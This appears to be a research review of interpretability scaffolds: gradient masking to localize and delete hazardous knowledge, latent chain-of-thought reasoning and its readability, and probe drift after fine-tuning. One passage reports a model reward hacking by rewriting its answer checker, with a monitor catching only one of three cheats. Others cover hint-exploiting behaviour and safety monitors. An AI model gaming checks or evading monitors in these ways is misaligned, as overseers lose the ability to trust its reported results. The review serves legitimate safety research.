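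Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that represents each handwritten digit by 32 numbers. Gradients from digits 0 to 4 could pass only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. A penalty on large activations encouraged the two halves to specialise. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on each half, like a fresh probe, without letting it affect the encoding. The decoder for the bottom half could reproduce digits 5 to 9 but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The split was not trivial to achieve, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits also encodes the other five well.

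In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state of 13 layers. Increasing that number in the trained model made it write about California. This is close to what a concept scaffold is meant to achieve, because people know where the concept is and changing it has the expected effect. But the same number was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed.

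They call this effect absorption. To see how it could arise, suppose the output for any text about California is r + s, where r is an ordinary weight and s a reserved one, and the target is 1. At the start r = 0.2 and s = 0, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, a labelled example raises s by 0.4 and leaves r unchanged. The next example is unlabelled, so it updates both weights, but the error is now 0.4 and each weight rises by 0.2. Without the reserved weight, the unlabelled example would have raised r by 0.4.

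Absorption helps with removing knowledge, because the labels don't have to cover every relevant text. It is a drawback for a named concept, because the part of the model reserved for it also holds other things. A mask also selects data rather than a meaning, so neurons reserved for x-rays with bone spurs could also learn joint narrowing.

Deleting the part of a model reserved for certain knowledge tests whether the knowledge stayed there. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. Because the deletion damaged the model broadly, the increase on virology texts is not by itself evidence that the virology knowledge was in those neurons.

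The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and retrained it briefly on two virology examples. After this, its loss was 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above the original level on general text. This difference is better evidence that some virology knowledge had been in the deleted neurons, and it was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement. They also report that the results depend heavily on which data they route, where they route it and how strong the masks are.

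### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the earlier method in two ways. It masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients, which blocks some updates that the earlier method let through. It also trains the rest of the network to work without the part reserved for the knowledge to be removed, such as biology.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
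|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Reserved part set to zero | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Masking gradients during training localizes the knowledge to be removed in a reserved set of weights, which are permanently set to zero afterward. On other subjects, the network trains without the reserved weights, which works like CREAM's dropout and keeps the rest of the network from relying on them.

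Their first test used stories in English and Spanish and a model with 64 million parameters. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block for Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of what the unlabelled text could teach had ended up outside the reserved part. The share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. (Shilov and colleagues call this share "leakage", but it is not concept leakage.)

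They also looked for absorption directly. When they processed unlabelled Spanish text without any masks, its gradients fell mainly on the reserved weights.

The second test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, deleting the reserved part removed more biology knowledge than training without the biology articles did, and more than leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science as well. Reaching that performance took about 5% more computation.

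A high loss after deletion might only mean that the model's knowledge of biology was hidden, so the researchers trained the model on biology again. It took 350 steps to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text, compared with 50 steps for a model that had lost its biology knowledge through RMU, a standard post-training unlearning method. Models trained on filtered text took 325 to 350 steps, so deletion removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as leaving the articles out of training. The models were small, though, and the researchers measured only prediction loss, not performance on biology questions.

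### Masks on a model that is already trained

All these models had masks from the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied similar rules to language models that were already trained. These models were made up of many "experts", small subnetworks of which only a few process each token. The researchers added new experts, trained only those on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text, and trained the models to send hazardous text to the new experts. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the old experts and in shared layers that this training never updated, so masks that control where new learning goes don't reliably remove what a network learned earlier.

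The full method therefore adds a light unlearning step for the knowledge that remains. In one 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by 48.4 points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3. The unlearning step may account for part of the low final score, so that score doesn't isolate how much of the hazardous knowledge was stored in the deleted experts.

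Masks applied to a finished model work better when the behaviour is new to it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat by rewriting the code that checked its answer, and an automatic monitor could detect only one of the three ways to do this. The researchers added two sets of neurons to the model. They trained only the "forget" set on attempts that the monitor flagged, and both sets on all other attempts.

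Before deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it hardly cheated, and it still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In a control model, every attempt had updated both sets, and deleting the same forget set still left it cheating in roughly 22% of attempts. The masks must therefore have helped to concentrate the cheating in the deleted neurons.

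Masks can also provide a known answer for testing other methods. *LACUNA* (2026) divides personal profiles into six groups and uses separate masks to write each group into its own known set of parameters. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the parameters that hold the facts it is supposed to remove. A network with "bone spur" written into known neurons would allow a similar check on probes and ablations, which researchers usually have to judge without knowing the right answer.

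## Models whose written reasoning steps are removed

Language models usually solve multi-step problems more accurately if they first write out the intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. People can read these steps, but they are slow to produce because the model runs once for every token. Several methods therefore use written steps as a scaffold during training and then run the model without them. The deployed model may or may not still work out the same intermediate results, and it may or may not use them to reach its answer.

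### Passing hidden vectors forward

Suppose a farmer picks 30% of 120 melons one day and three quarters of the rest the next day, and we want to know how many are left. The written steps are 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21.

An ordinary language model computes a hidden state at its last position, and its output layer turns that state into a probability for every token it knows. The model picks one, such as "36", looks up the input vector for that token and feeds it back in. A latent reasoning model skips the choice of token and feeds the hidden state itself back in. If U is the sequence of input vectors so far and H(U) is the final hidden state, then

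zₖ = H(Uₖ₋₁), and Uₖ is Uₖ₋₁ with zₖ added at the end.

After a fixed number of these vectors, often six, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text and it writes the answer. The question stays in the model's context throughout, so the model can take information directly from it instead of using the vectors.

### Coconut and CODI

Coconut, from 2024, starts with a model that writes all its steps and replaces one more step with hidden vectors at each stage. In the first stage, the vectors replace "0.3 × 120 = 36" and the model writes the other three steps. In the next stage it writes only the last two, and so on until it writes only the answer. By then the loss covers only the answer, so it doesn't require any vector to encode 36.

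CODI (2025) trains one model both as a teacher, which writes out the reasoning steps before the answer, and as a student, which produces hidden vectors instead of the steps. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon just before the answer. This trains the student to reach the state that the written reasoning leads to, but it doesn't assign particular steps to particular vectors.

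### SIM-CoT

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that this loose guidance can make training collapse. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic word problems generally rose as they increased the number of vectors from one to four, but with five it fell as low as 12.5%. GPT-2, a small language model, scored 19.1% when they trained it to answer immediately. The failed model's vectors had become nearly identical. The average distance between them was 4.21, compared with 28.34 in a successful model with five vectors. When the researchers read the failed vectors through the output layer, they found mostly numbers and almost no operators such as + or −.

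The remedy is an auxiliary decoder, a second language model with the same architecture as the first. For each k, the decoder receives vector zₖ and has to write step k. If yₖ,ₜ is token t of that step, the loss is

L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, earlier tokens of step k),

and the total is λ_step·L_step + λ_lm·L_answer. The decoder's errors flow back through zₖ into the main model, so the first vector has to help the decoder write "0.3 × 120 = 36", the second "120 − 36 = 84", and so on. After training, the developers discard the decoder, and the deployed model runs as fast as it would have without it.

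The loss from an auxiliary head trains a network to hold content but not to use it. The decoder works like a large auxiliary head, except that its loss can also train the model to use some of the content. Each vector is an input to the next, and the same weights produce them all, so the loss on step 2 can train the model to read 36 from the first vector. But the model could also recalculate 36 from the question, and only the answer loss trains it to use the vectors when it writes the answer.

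The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Base model | Method | Without decoder | With decoder | Writing its steps | Answering immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% | 28.8% |
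| Llama 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 38.3% |
| Llama 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

The decoder also kept training stable with 8 or 16 vectors, where Coconut alone collapsed. It helped Coconut far more than CODI, which already had some guidance from its teacher. On GPT-2 the best version beat a model that writes its steps, but the two larger models stayed 7 to 9 points behind.

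Llama 1B did worse with a larger decoder than with none. It scored 52.7% without a decoder, 56.1% with one its own size, 50.4% with a 3B decoder and 50.0% with an 8B one. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger decoders' representations did not match the smaller model's. Another possibility is that a stronger decoder can write the step from a less precise vector, so the model need not encode the step as precisely.

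### What the training decoder can show

To show that the vectors hold readable steps, Wei and colleagues reattached the training decoder, which wrote out the four steps of the melon problem in the right order. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker kind of test because the decoder and the vectors were trained together. The decoder also receives the earlier tokens of each step, so once it has written "120 − 36 =", it can calculate 84 even if the vector doesn't contain it. The evidence consists of a handful of worked examples, which leave out the later vectors that merely repeated the answer.

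One could avoid these problems by fitting new probes for each intermediate result to both the deployed model and a matching Coconut model trained without the decoder. Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, did fit new probes to SIM-CoT, but for a different property. They added a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and tested whether a monitor could detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The published SIM-CoT model did not exploit hints on arithmetic, so they first trained it further until it did. Probes on the activations at the answer were the most consistent monitors. A classifier applied to text decoded from the vectors did about as well on arithmetic but not on commonsense questions. The decoded text can therefore miss information found in the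 activations, at least on some tasks.

### Changing the vectors

The three main causal studies all tested Coconut, and two of them also tested CODI. None tested SIM-CoT.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report the most negative results in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five Coconut vectors. They then had each model answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the reasoning from a different question swapped in.

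| Base model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

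Accuracy collapsed with the wrong written steps but hardly changed with the wrong vectors. In a second test, researchers pushed hidden states along a probe's direction to make harmful requests look safe to the model. On Llama 3 8B, this changed the response as intended in 50% of cases when they altered the written reasoning, but in 5% when they altered the vectors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders, which is a stronger claim than their tests support. They trained the models to reason on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about categories, but then tested them on general knowledge and harmful requests. The models may not have needed the vectors for those tests.

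Latent reasoning vectors matter more for arithmetic than for commonsense questions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1B Llama and Qwen3-4B, each with six vectors. They set one vector to zero, let the model compute the later ones, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K it changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models, while on commonsense questions it mostly changed in under 10%. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones. As with any zero ablation, these figures may be too high because the zeroed vector is an unfamiliar input, or too low because other vectors hold the same information.

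They also traced how changing one step or vector affects later ones. In models that write their steps, a change mostly affected the next step. In models that use hidden vectors, the effect often skipped ahead, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector straight to the last. The vectors therefore don't form a sequence in which each depends mainly on the one before. On yes-or-no questions, the models' own output favoured one answer from early on, while a separate readout found support for both answers until the final vector, so what can be read from a vector can differ from what the output reflects.

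### Stopping early, and finding the steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the models need the vectors at all. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama 1B, and cut the reasoning short by inserting the end marker after zero to five of the six vectors. On ProntoQA and a harder logic dataset, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. This supports the suspicion that ProntoQA was a poor dataset for training Zhang and colleagues' models. On arithmetic, the models needed at least some of their vectors.

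Next they trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning steps, or after reasoning with vectors, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic sets, vectors were at most 0.3 points better than answering immediately. Even on arithmetic, vectors gave a clear advantage in only one of four models, CODI on GPT-2, where they added 5.9 points. In two models the difference was under a point, and in CODI on Llama 1B vectors were 2.4 points worse. Much of the benefit of written steps may therefore go into the model's weights during training and not depend on the vectors.

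For arithmetic, they then looked for the written steps inside the vectors. They passed each vector through the model's own output layer, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, and searched backwards from the answer for each step's numbers in a valid order. Depending on the model, they found a complete correct solution 65% to 93% of the time when the model was right and 24% to 36% of the time when it was wrong. As a control, they searched for five solutions borrowed from other problems and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. In these searches, operands could be taken from the question. When this wasn't allowed, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly stored results rather than the operands.

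This is good evidence that intermediate results are decodable, even in models with no decoder to enforce them, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe call it correlational. They also changed a number in the question and checked that the result in the vector changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correct answers. But changing the question changes the vector and the answer together, so even a perfect score would not show that the answer depends on the vector.

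### A swap with a predictable result

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) offers a cleaner test of whether a model uses its intermediate results. It pairs short sequential problems, A and B, that end with the same input but have different intermediate results and therefore different answers. It then copies the activations at one vector's position from B into A. If the model uses the intermediate result, it should now give B's answer.

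It did so in 80.1% of cases at the first vector and 71.5% at the second, but in only 0.5% at the fifth and never at the sixth. The early vectors therefore carried the intermediate result to the answer, and by the fifth the model no longer used it. A researcher who tested only a late vector would have wrongly concluded that the model never used the intermediate result.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, also argue that hidden vectors guide the answer, but their figures are less convincing. The vectors were trained without supervision of individual steps. A linear map from them could predict the hidden states of a model that writes its steps, so their content is again decodable. However, removing every vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing all the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% when written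 steps were replaced. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers, but the researchers had chosen the most effective edits by following the gradient towards the correct answer. Such an edit shows that a vector can affect the answer, but it is little evidence of what the model normally reads from that vector.

The evidence that models use these steps is strongest on short sequential problems and moderate on arithmetic, and there is little evidence of use on logic puzzles or general knowledge. To test whether SIM-CoT's decoder changes this, a researcher could run the same swap on SIM-CoT and on a twin trained without the decoder. In the melon problem, the researcher could replace the first vector with one from a version that has 40% instead of 30%, where the first result is 48 and the final answer is 18. If SIM-CoT switched to 18 more often than its twin, the decoder would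 have made the model use the step more and made the step easier to read.

### Supervising through the model's own output layer

SIM-CoT trains the vectors through a component that the deployed model lacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, June 2026) introduced LOTUS, which trains the vectors through the output layer that the model also uses for its answer.

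LOTUS does not produce its vectors one after another. It adds 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and refines all of them together by running the whole network over them repeatedly. Each block stands for one step. After the last pass, position j of block i has to predict token j of step i:

L_step = average over i and j of CE(output layer(hᵢ,ⱼ), Tᵢ,ⱼ),

where hᵢ,ⱼ is the hidden vector, Tᵢ,ⱼ is the correct token, CE is the usual prediction loss, and positions beyond the end of a step don't count. The answer has its own loss, which the model computes from the question and the finished vectors. When training ends, the step loss goes but the output layer stays, so anyone with the deployed model can still read the vectors.

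Fan and colleagues also built LOTUS-aux, the same network with a separate decoder in the style of SIM-CoT. On Llama 3B the two versions were about equally accurate on GSM8K, at 70.0% and 69.9%. Training with no step loss gave 63.3%, and written steps gave 71.5%. On smaller models the direct version was more accurate, at 57.3% versus 55.4% on Llama 1B and 44.1% versus 35.5% on GPT-2. They then measured how often each reader's top-ranked token was the correct token of the written steps.

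| Version | Reader | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | The model's own output layer | 70.9% |
| LOTUS-aux | The decoder, writing each step by itself | 64.5% |
| LOTUS-aux | The decoder, given the correct earlier tokens | 84.3% |
| LOTUS-aux | Only the decoder's output layer | 12.4% |

The LOTUS-aux rows are also relevant to SIM-CoT's examples. The decoder gained 20 points from seeing the correct earlier tokens and could read very little without its inner layers, so part of the vectors' apparent clarity came from the decoder's own computation. Removing the inner layers is a somewhat unfair test of the vectors, because the remaining layer was never trained to read them directly. LOTUS's own output layer isn't an independent probe either, since it was trained on the same targets, but it does much less computation than the decoder.

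Sharing an output layer does not by itself make the answer depend on the steps. The output layer could decode a step's token from one part of a vector, while the attention layers that help produce the answer use another part, or the question.

One reason to hope for a closer tie is that many language models use the same table of token vectors for input and output. In these models, training a vector to predict "36" also pushes it towards the input vector for "36", which the model already processes as a word. Chang and colleagues make a similar argument about why feeding hidden states back in works at all.

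Fan and colleagues' other experiments are suggestive but inconclusive. When they trained without the answer loss, the output layer decoded only 9.1% of step tokens correctly, and without the step loss it decoded 9.4%. The first figure is surprising because the step loss directly rewards this decoding. It may mean that the answer loss helps the vectors form coherent steps, or only that training went badly without it. Cutting the number of passes from six to three in the finished model lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 55.0%, so the answer depends on the repeated computation. But the cut damages both readable and unreadable content in the vectors, so it doesn't show which of them the answer depends on.

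Some of the readable content probably goes unused. For problems with two valid solutions, Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that appear only in the solution missing from the dataset. In LOTUS, 64.0% of these numbers were among the output layer's top five predictions at one or more positions. Either solution is enough to reach the answer, so some of these numbers may play no part in it. None of these experiments changes a single readable number and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

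### Delayed supervision

Output-layer supervision makes a stronger tie when the supervised output is itself an answer. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, used it in September on models that compress what they read into a memory of limited size. Their scaffold is a set of extra questions and not written reasoning. During training, the model reads a long stream of events from a text game, such as someone putting a key in the pantry and later moving it to the bedroom. At least 4,096 tokens and 16 other changes later, a question asks where the key is. The model answers on a side branch, which the training procedure then discards, so the main stream never contains the question or its answer. The loss is

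L = α·L_next-token + β·L_answer.

In a purely recurrent model such as DeltaNet, information about the old event can reach the answer only through the memory. The model can't lower the answer loss by storing "bedroom" in a form that only a separate decoder can read, because its ordinary output has to produce the word. For these questions, training therefore rewards storing the fact and using it together. LOTUS trains its vectors to predict step tokens that the deployed model never writes, and the model can also draw on the question, which stays in its context, to produce the answer.

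The gains carried over to tests outside training. On BABILong, which hides simple facts in long texts, a model called LaCT rose from 25.6% with event text alone to 31.1% with the added questions. DeltaNet rose from 21.2% to 22.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Each result comes from a single training run. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of practice at answering questions and then stopping. They also did not test how the memory represents the fact. A correct answer of "bedroom" shows that the model kept and used the fact, but inspecting the memory before the model answers would still require a probe.

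## What further training does, and how to keep the structure

Developers often keep training a model after removing its training scaffold, for example to adapt it to new text or to X-rays from another hospital. A probe that read a concept before this training may fail afterwards because of drift or erosion. In drift, the hidden state still contains the concept but the old probe no longer fits, so a new probe is enough to read it. In erosion, the model loses the information itself, so a new probe fails too and the structure that the scaffold helped create is gone.

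### Drift

In the earlier two-number example, x-rays A and B have hidden states (0.2, +1) and (0.2, −1). The first number represents joint narrowing, and the probe predicts a spur whenever the second is above zero. If further training swaps the two numbers, A becomes (+1, 0.2) and B becomes (−1, 0.2). The old probe still uses the second number, which now represents narrowing, so it predicts a spur in both. A newly trained probe would use the first number and get both right. If training had instead turned both states into (0.2, 0), no probe could distinguish A from B.

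Researchers can repair drift without concept labels if they still have the old model. They run the same inputs through both versions and fit an affine map, a matrix M and a constant vector b that turn new states into old ones. They then apply the old probe, w·h + c, to the mapped states:

w·(M·h_new + b) + c = (Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·b + c).

The right side is itself a linear probe on the new state, so a successful repair shows that the concept is still linearly decodable. If even the best linear probe on the new states fails, no affine map can make the old probe work.

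Dingeto tested this on models from three training runs. The old probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. Affine maps fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of states made them perform as well as probes made for the new states. Dingeto reports success in all nine cases, but only three concern further training. The other six moved probes between models with different random starts. In the three cases that Dingeto analysed in more detail, the drift went well beyond a rotation. Rotating the states recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery required a map that also changed 16 to 64 directions.

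Drift also affects larger models, as Duan found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan fitted linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and reused the probes unchanged. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

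| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Most of the damage was drift. In 42 cases where Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In a separate set of tests, affine maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or got above 0.70, but many repairs did far better. The personal-data probes started with an AUC of about 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted on wrongly paired states made the probes worse, so the repair depends on pairing the states correctly.

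Across all the updates, 57% of personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of refusal probes. This may be partly because some updates trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data. However, training on safety behaviour left the refusal probes fairly stable, so the subject of the fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict which probes will fail.

Duan's results are reassuring about concepts that a model learned in ordinary training, without a scaffold. They don't show that a scaffold's extra structure would survive further training. The updates also used LoRA, which limits how far they can change the network.

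### Fine-tuning Pythia-160M without its heads

Dingeto tested that directly, using the Pythia-160M model trained with auxiliary heads for 64 designated words, the balanced loss and a head weight of 0.1. Dingeto removed the heads and trained the model on next-word prediction alone for 2,000 steps, or 131 million tokens. The text came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, whereas the earlier training used the Pile, a more varied collection. The twin model received the same fine-tuning. At each checkpoint Dingeto fitted new linear probes, so that drift could not lower the scores, and tested them on separate text.

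The table splits the designated words into Dingeto's two groups and also covers the harder task of naming the word eight positions back. The twin's scores are in brackets.

| Step | First word group, AUC | Surplus left | Second word group, AUC | Surplus left | Word eight back, accuracy | Surplus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 (0.768) | 100% | 0.992 (0.796) | 100% | 99.1% (11.5%) | 100% |
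| 250 | 0.827 (0.769) | 27% | 0.849 (0.795) | 28% | 32.0% (15.1%) | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.806 (0.771) | 16% | 0.823 (0.795) | 14% | 18.0% (11.8%) | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.789 (0.770) | 9% | 0.812 (0.793) | 10% | 16.9% (13.6%) | 4% |

The surplus is the scaffolded model's lead over its twin. For the first word group, it starts at 0.215 (0.983 − 0.768). It falls to 0.058 (0.827 − 0.769) at step 250, which is 27% of its starting value, and to 0.019 (0.789 − 0.770) at step 2,000, which is 9%.

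The first 250 steps removed nearly three quarters of the word-presence surplus. They used about 16 million tokens, roughly 3% of the 500 million that the model had seen while training with its heads. The lead was still shrinking between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it may fall below the value in the last row with more training. For the word eight positions back, the final lead of 3.3 points is no larger than the twin's own change between checkpoints, so the true lead may be zero.

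Fine-tuning did not make the model harder to read in general. Probes for words that no head had covered scored 0.808 at the start and 0.802 at the end, and the twin's word-presence scores barely changed. The change of text was not the cause either. When Dingeto repeated the fine-tuning on new text from the Pile, the scores at step 2,000 were 0.790, 0.811 and 15.1%, almost the same as on FineWeb.

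The most likely explanation is that, without the head loss, training preserved only the structure needed to predict the next word. This would also explain why Duan's concepts survived, since ordinary training had produced them. It also suggests that a concept the task relies on would last longer than Dingeto's words, which hardly affected the model's behaviour even before fine-tuning. Dingeto did not compare used and unused concepts, though, so this remains a prediction.

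Each of these fine-tuning runs used one small model and a single seed. The probes were linear and were applied only to the sixth layer, so the words might still be decodable with a nonlinear probe or at another layer. But the drop in the first 250 steps is far larger than any change in the twin, so a probe score from before fine-tuning is poor evidence about the deployed model.

Models can also lose interpretable structure without performing worse. In another experiment, Dingeto trained models to bring their hidden states closer to a reconstruction of those states. The models predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes could no longer recover content that probes had recovered before this training.

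### Applying the head loss every tenth step

The obvious remedy is to keep the heads during fine-tuning and remove them only at the end. To save compute, Dingeto applied the head loss at every tenth step of the FineWeb run. At step 2,000, the two word groups had AUCs of 0.849 and 0.900, and accuracy on the word eight positions back was 89.1%.

Dingeto writes that occasional supervision retains "most decodability". That is true of the word eight positions back, where the model kept 75.5 points of its original 87.6-point surplus over the twin (86%). For word presence, it kept only 37% of the surplus in the first group (0.079 of 0.215) and 55% in the second (0.107 of 0.196). The scores were roughly stable from step 250, so occasional supervision seems to hold the structure at a lower level rather than just slow its decline.

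The kind of target may explain the difference. Word presence also needed a much higher head weight than the word eight positions back during the original training, at least with the plain loss. A developer with yes-or-no concepts such as "bone spur" should therefore expect results closer to the 37% and 55%, and might need to apply the loss more often or give it more weight. Dingeto tested only one interval, in one run.

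It is also uncertain how much intermittent supervision would harm prediction. Dingeto estimated the effect of continuous supervision from the original training, but did not measure the effect of the intermittent version. The heads need very little computation, so a hospital would save more by needing labels for only one batch in ten, whereas Dingeto's word labels came automatically from the text.

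Restoring the concepts only after fine-tuning looks less attractive, because in the original training the head for the word eight positions back was still near chance after 400 steps. Relearning might be faster than learning from scratch, but Dingeto did not test this.

Developers can also freeze every layer up to and including the one that held the concepts. The same input then always produces the same hidden state at that layer, which rules out drift and erosion there. But the frozen layers can't adapt to new data, and the layers above them can still stop using the concepts.

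### Other ways to hold concepts in place

Two other designs are meant to make concepts more permanent. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the concept layer stays in the deployed model. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025), training fixes each chosen concept to a preselected direction.

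| Remedy | Largest model | Known cost | Test after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head loss every tenth step (Dingeto) | 160 million parameters | Labels for a tenth of the batches; effect on prediction not measured | Yes, in one run |
| Concept layer kept in use (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | 4% of the parameters; effect on accuracy at this size unclear | Yes, but with concept losses still on |
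| Concept fixed to a direction (Fraser and Wielopolski) | Tiny networks that reproduce colours | Labels for about 0.1% of examples, plus hand-tuned loss weights | Only a weakening of some losses late in training |

### Keeping the concept layer

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models. Their model, Steerling-8B, splits its final hidden state h into three parts:

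h = k + u + e.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed ones, and e is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and e.

The split is exact because e is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to h, however little the concepts explain. The split therefore doesn't restrict what reaches the output, and deleting it would not change the deployed model's answers unless somebody had edited a concept. The developers push information into the concepts during training by applying dropout to e.

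In December 2025, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo described a stricter design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. It had no e, so every prediction had to pass through k and u. They called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues later kept e because models without it lost too much capability.

To measure the effect of keeping the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. The models with the layer did slightly worse, by a roughly constant amount. At 8 billion parameters, the researchers compared Steerling only with other developers' models, not with a version that lacked the layer. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six models of similar size. After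 instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five others. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation and on different data, so we can't tell from these gaps how much the concept layer lowered Steerling's scores.

The main measure of how much the concepts matter can also overstate their role. A word's score is the sum of a named part, an unnamed part and a leftover. The measure adds the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed parts and divides by the total absolute size of all three. If the named part is +5, the unnamed part is −5 and the leftover is +1, the measure gives 10/11, or 91%, even though the first two parts cancel and the final score equals the leftover. Steerling's 87.6% also includes unnamed concepts, so it is not the share that a person could explain with named ones.

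After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling was trained on another 150 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned. The first of these later stages raised the concepts' measured share from 85.1% to 87.6%, and the model's error in predicting named concepts stayed the same. Instruction tuning raised the share again, although Madsen and colleagues report more overlap between named and unnamed concepts. But the concept losses were on during all of this training except four phases of 90 steps, and the measurements were taken after the losses were turned back on. The results therefore support continued supervision in a large model but don't show what happens without it.

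Continued supervision did not always preserve the structure. In the last third of pretraining, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply even though the losses were still on. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two changes in their training schedule. The model was seeing text with most words hidden, and it was relying more on its own concept predictions instead of the correct labels.

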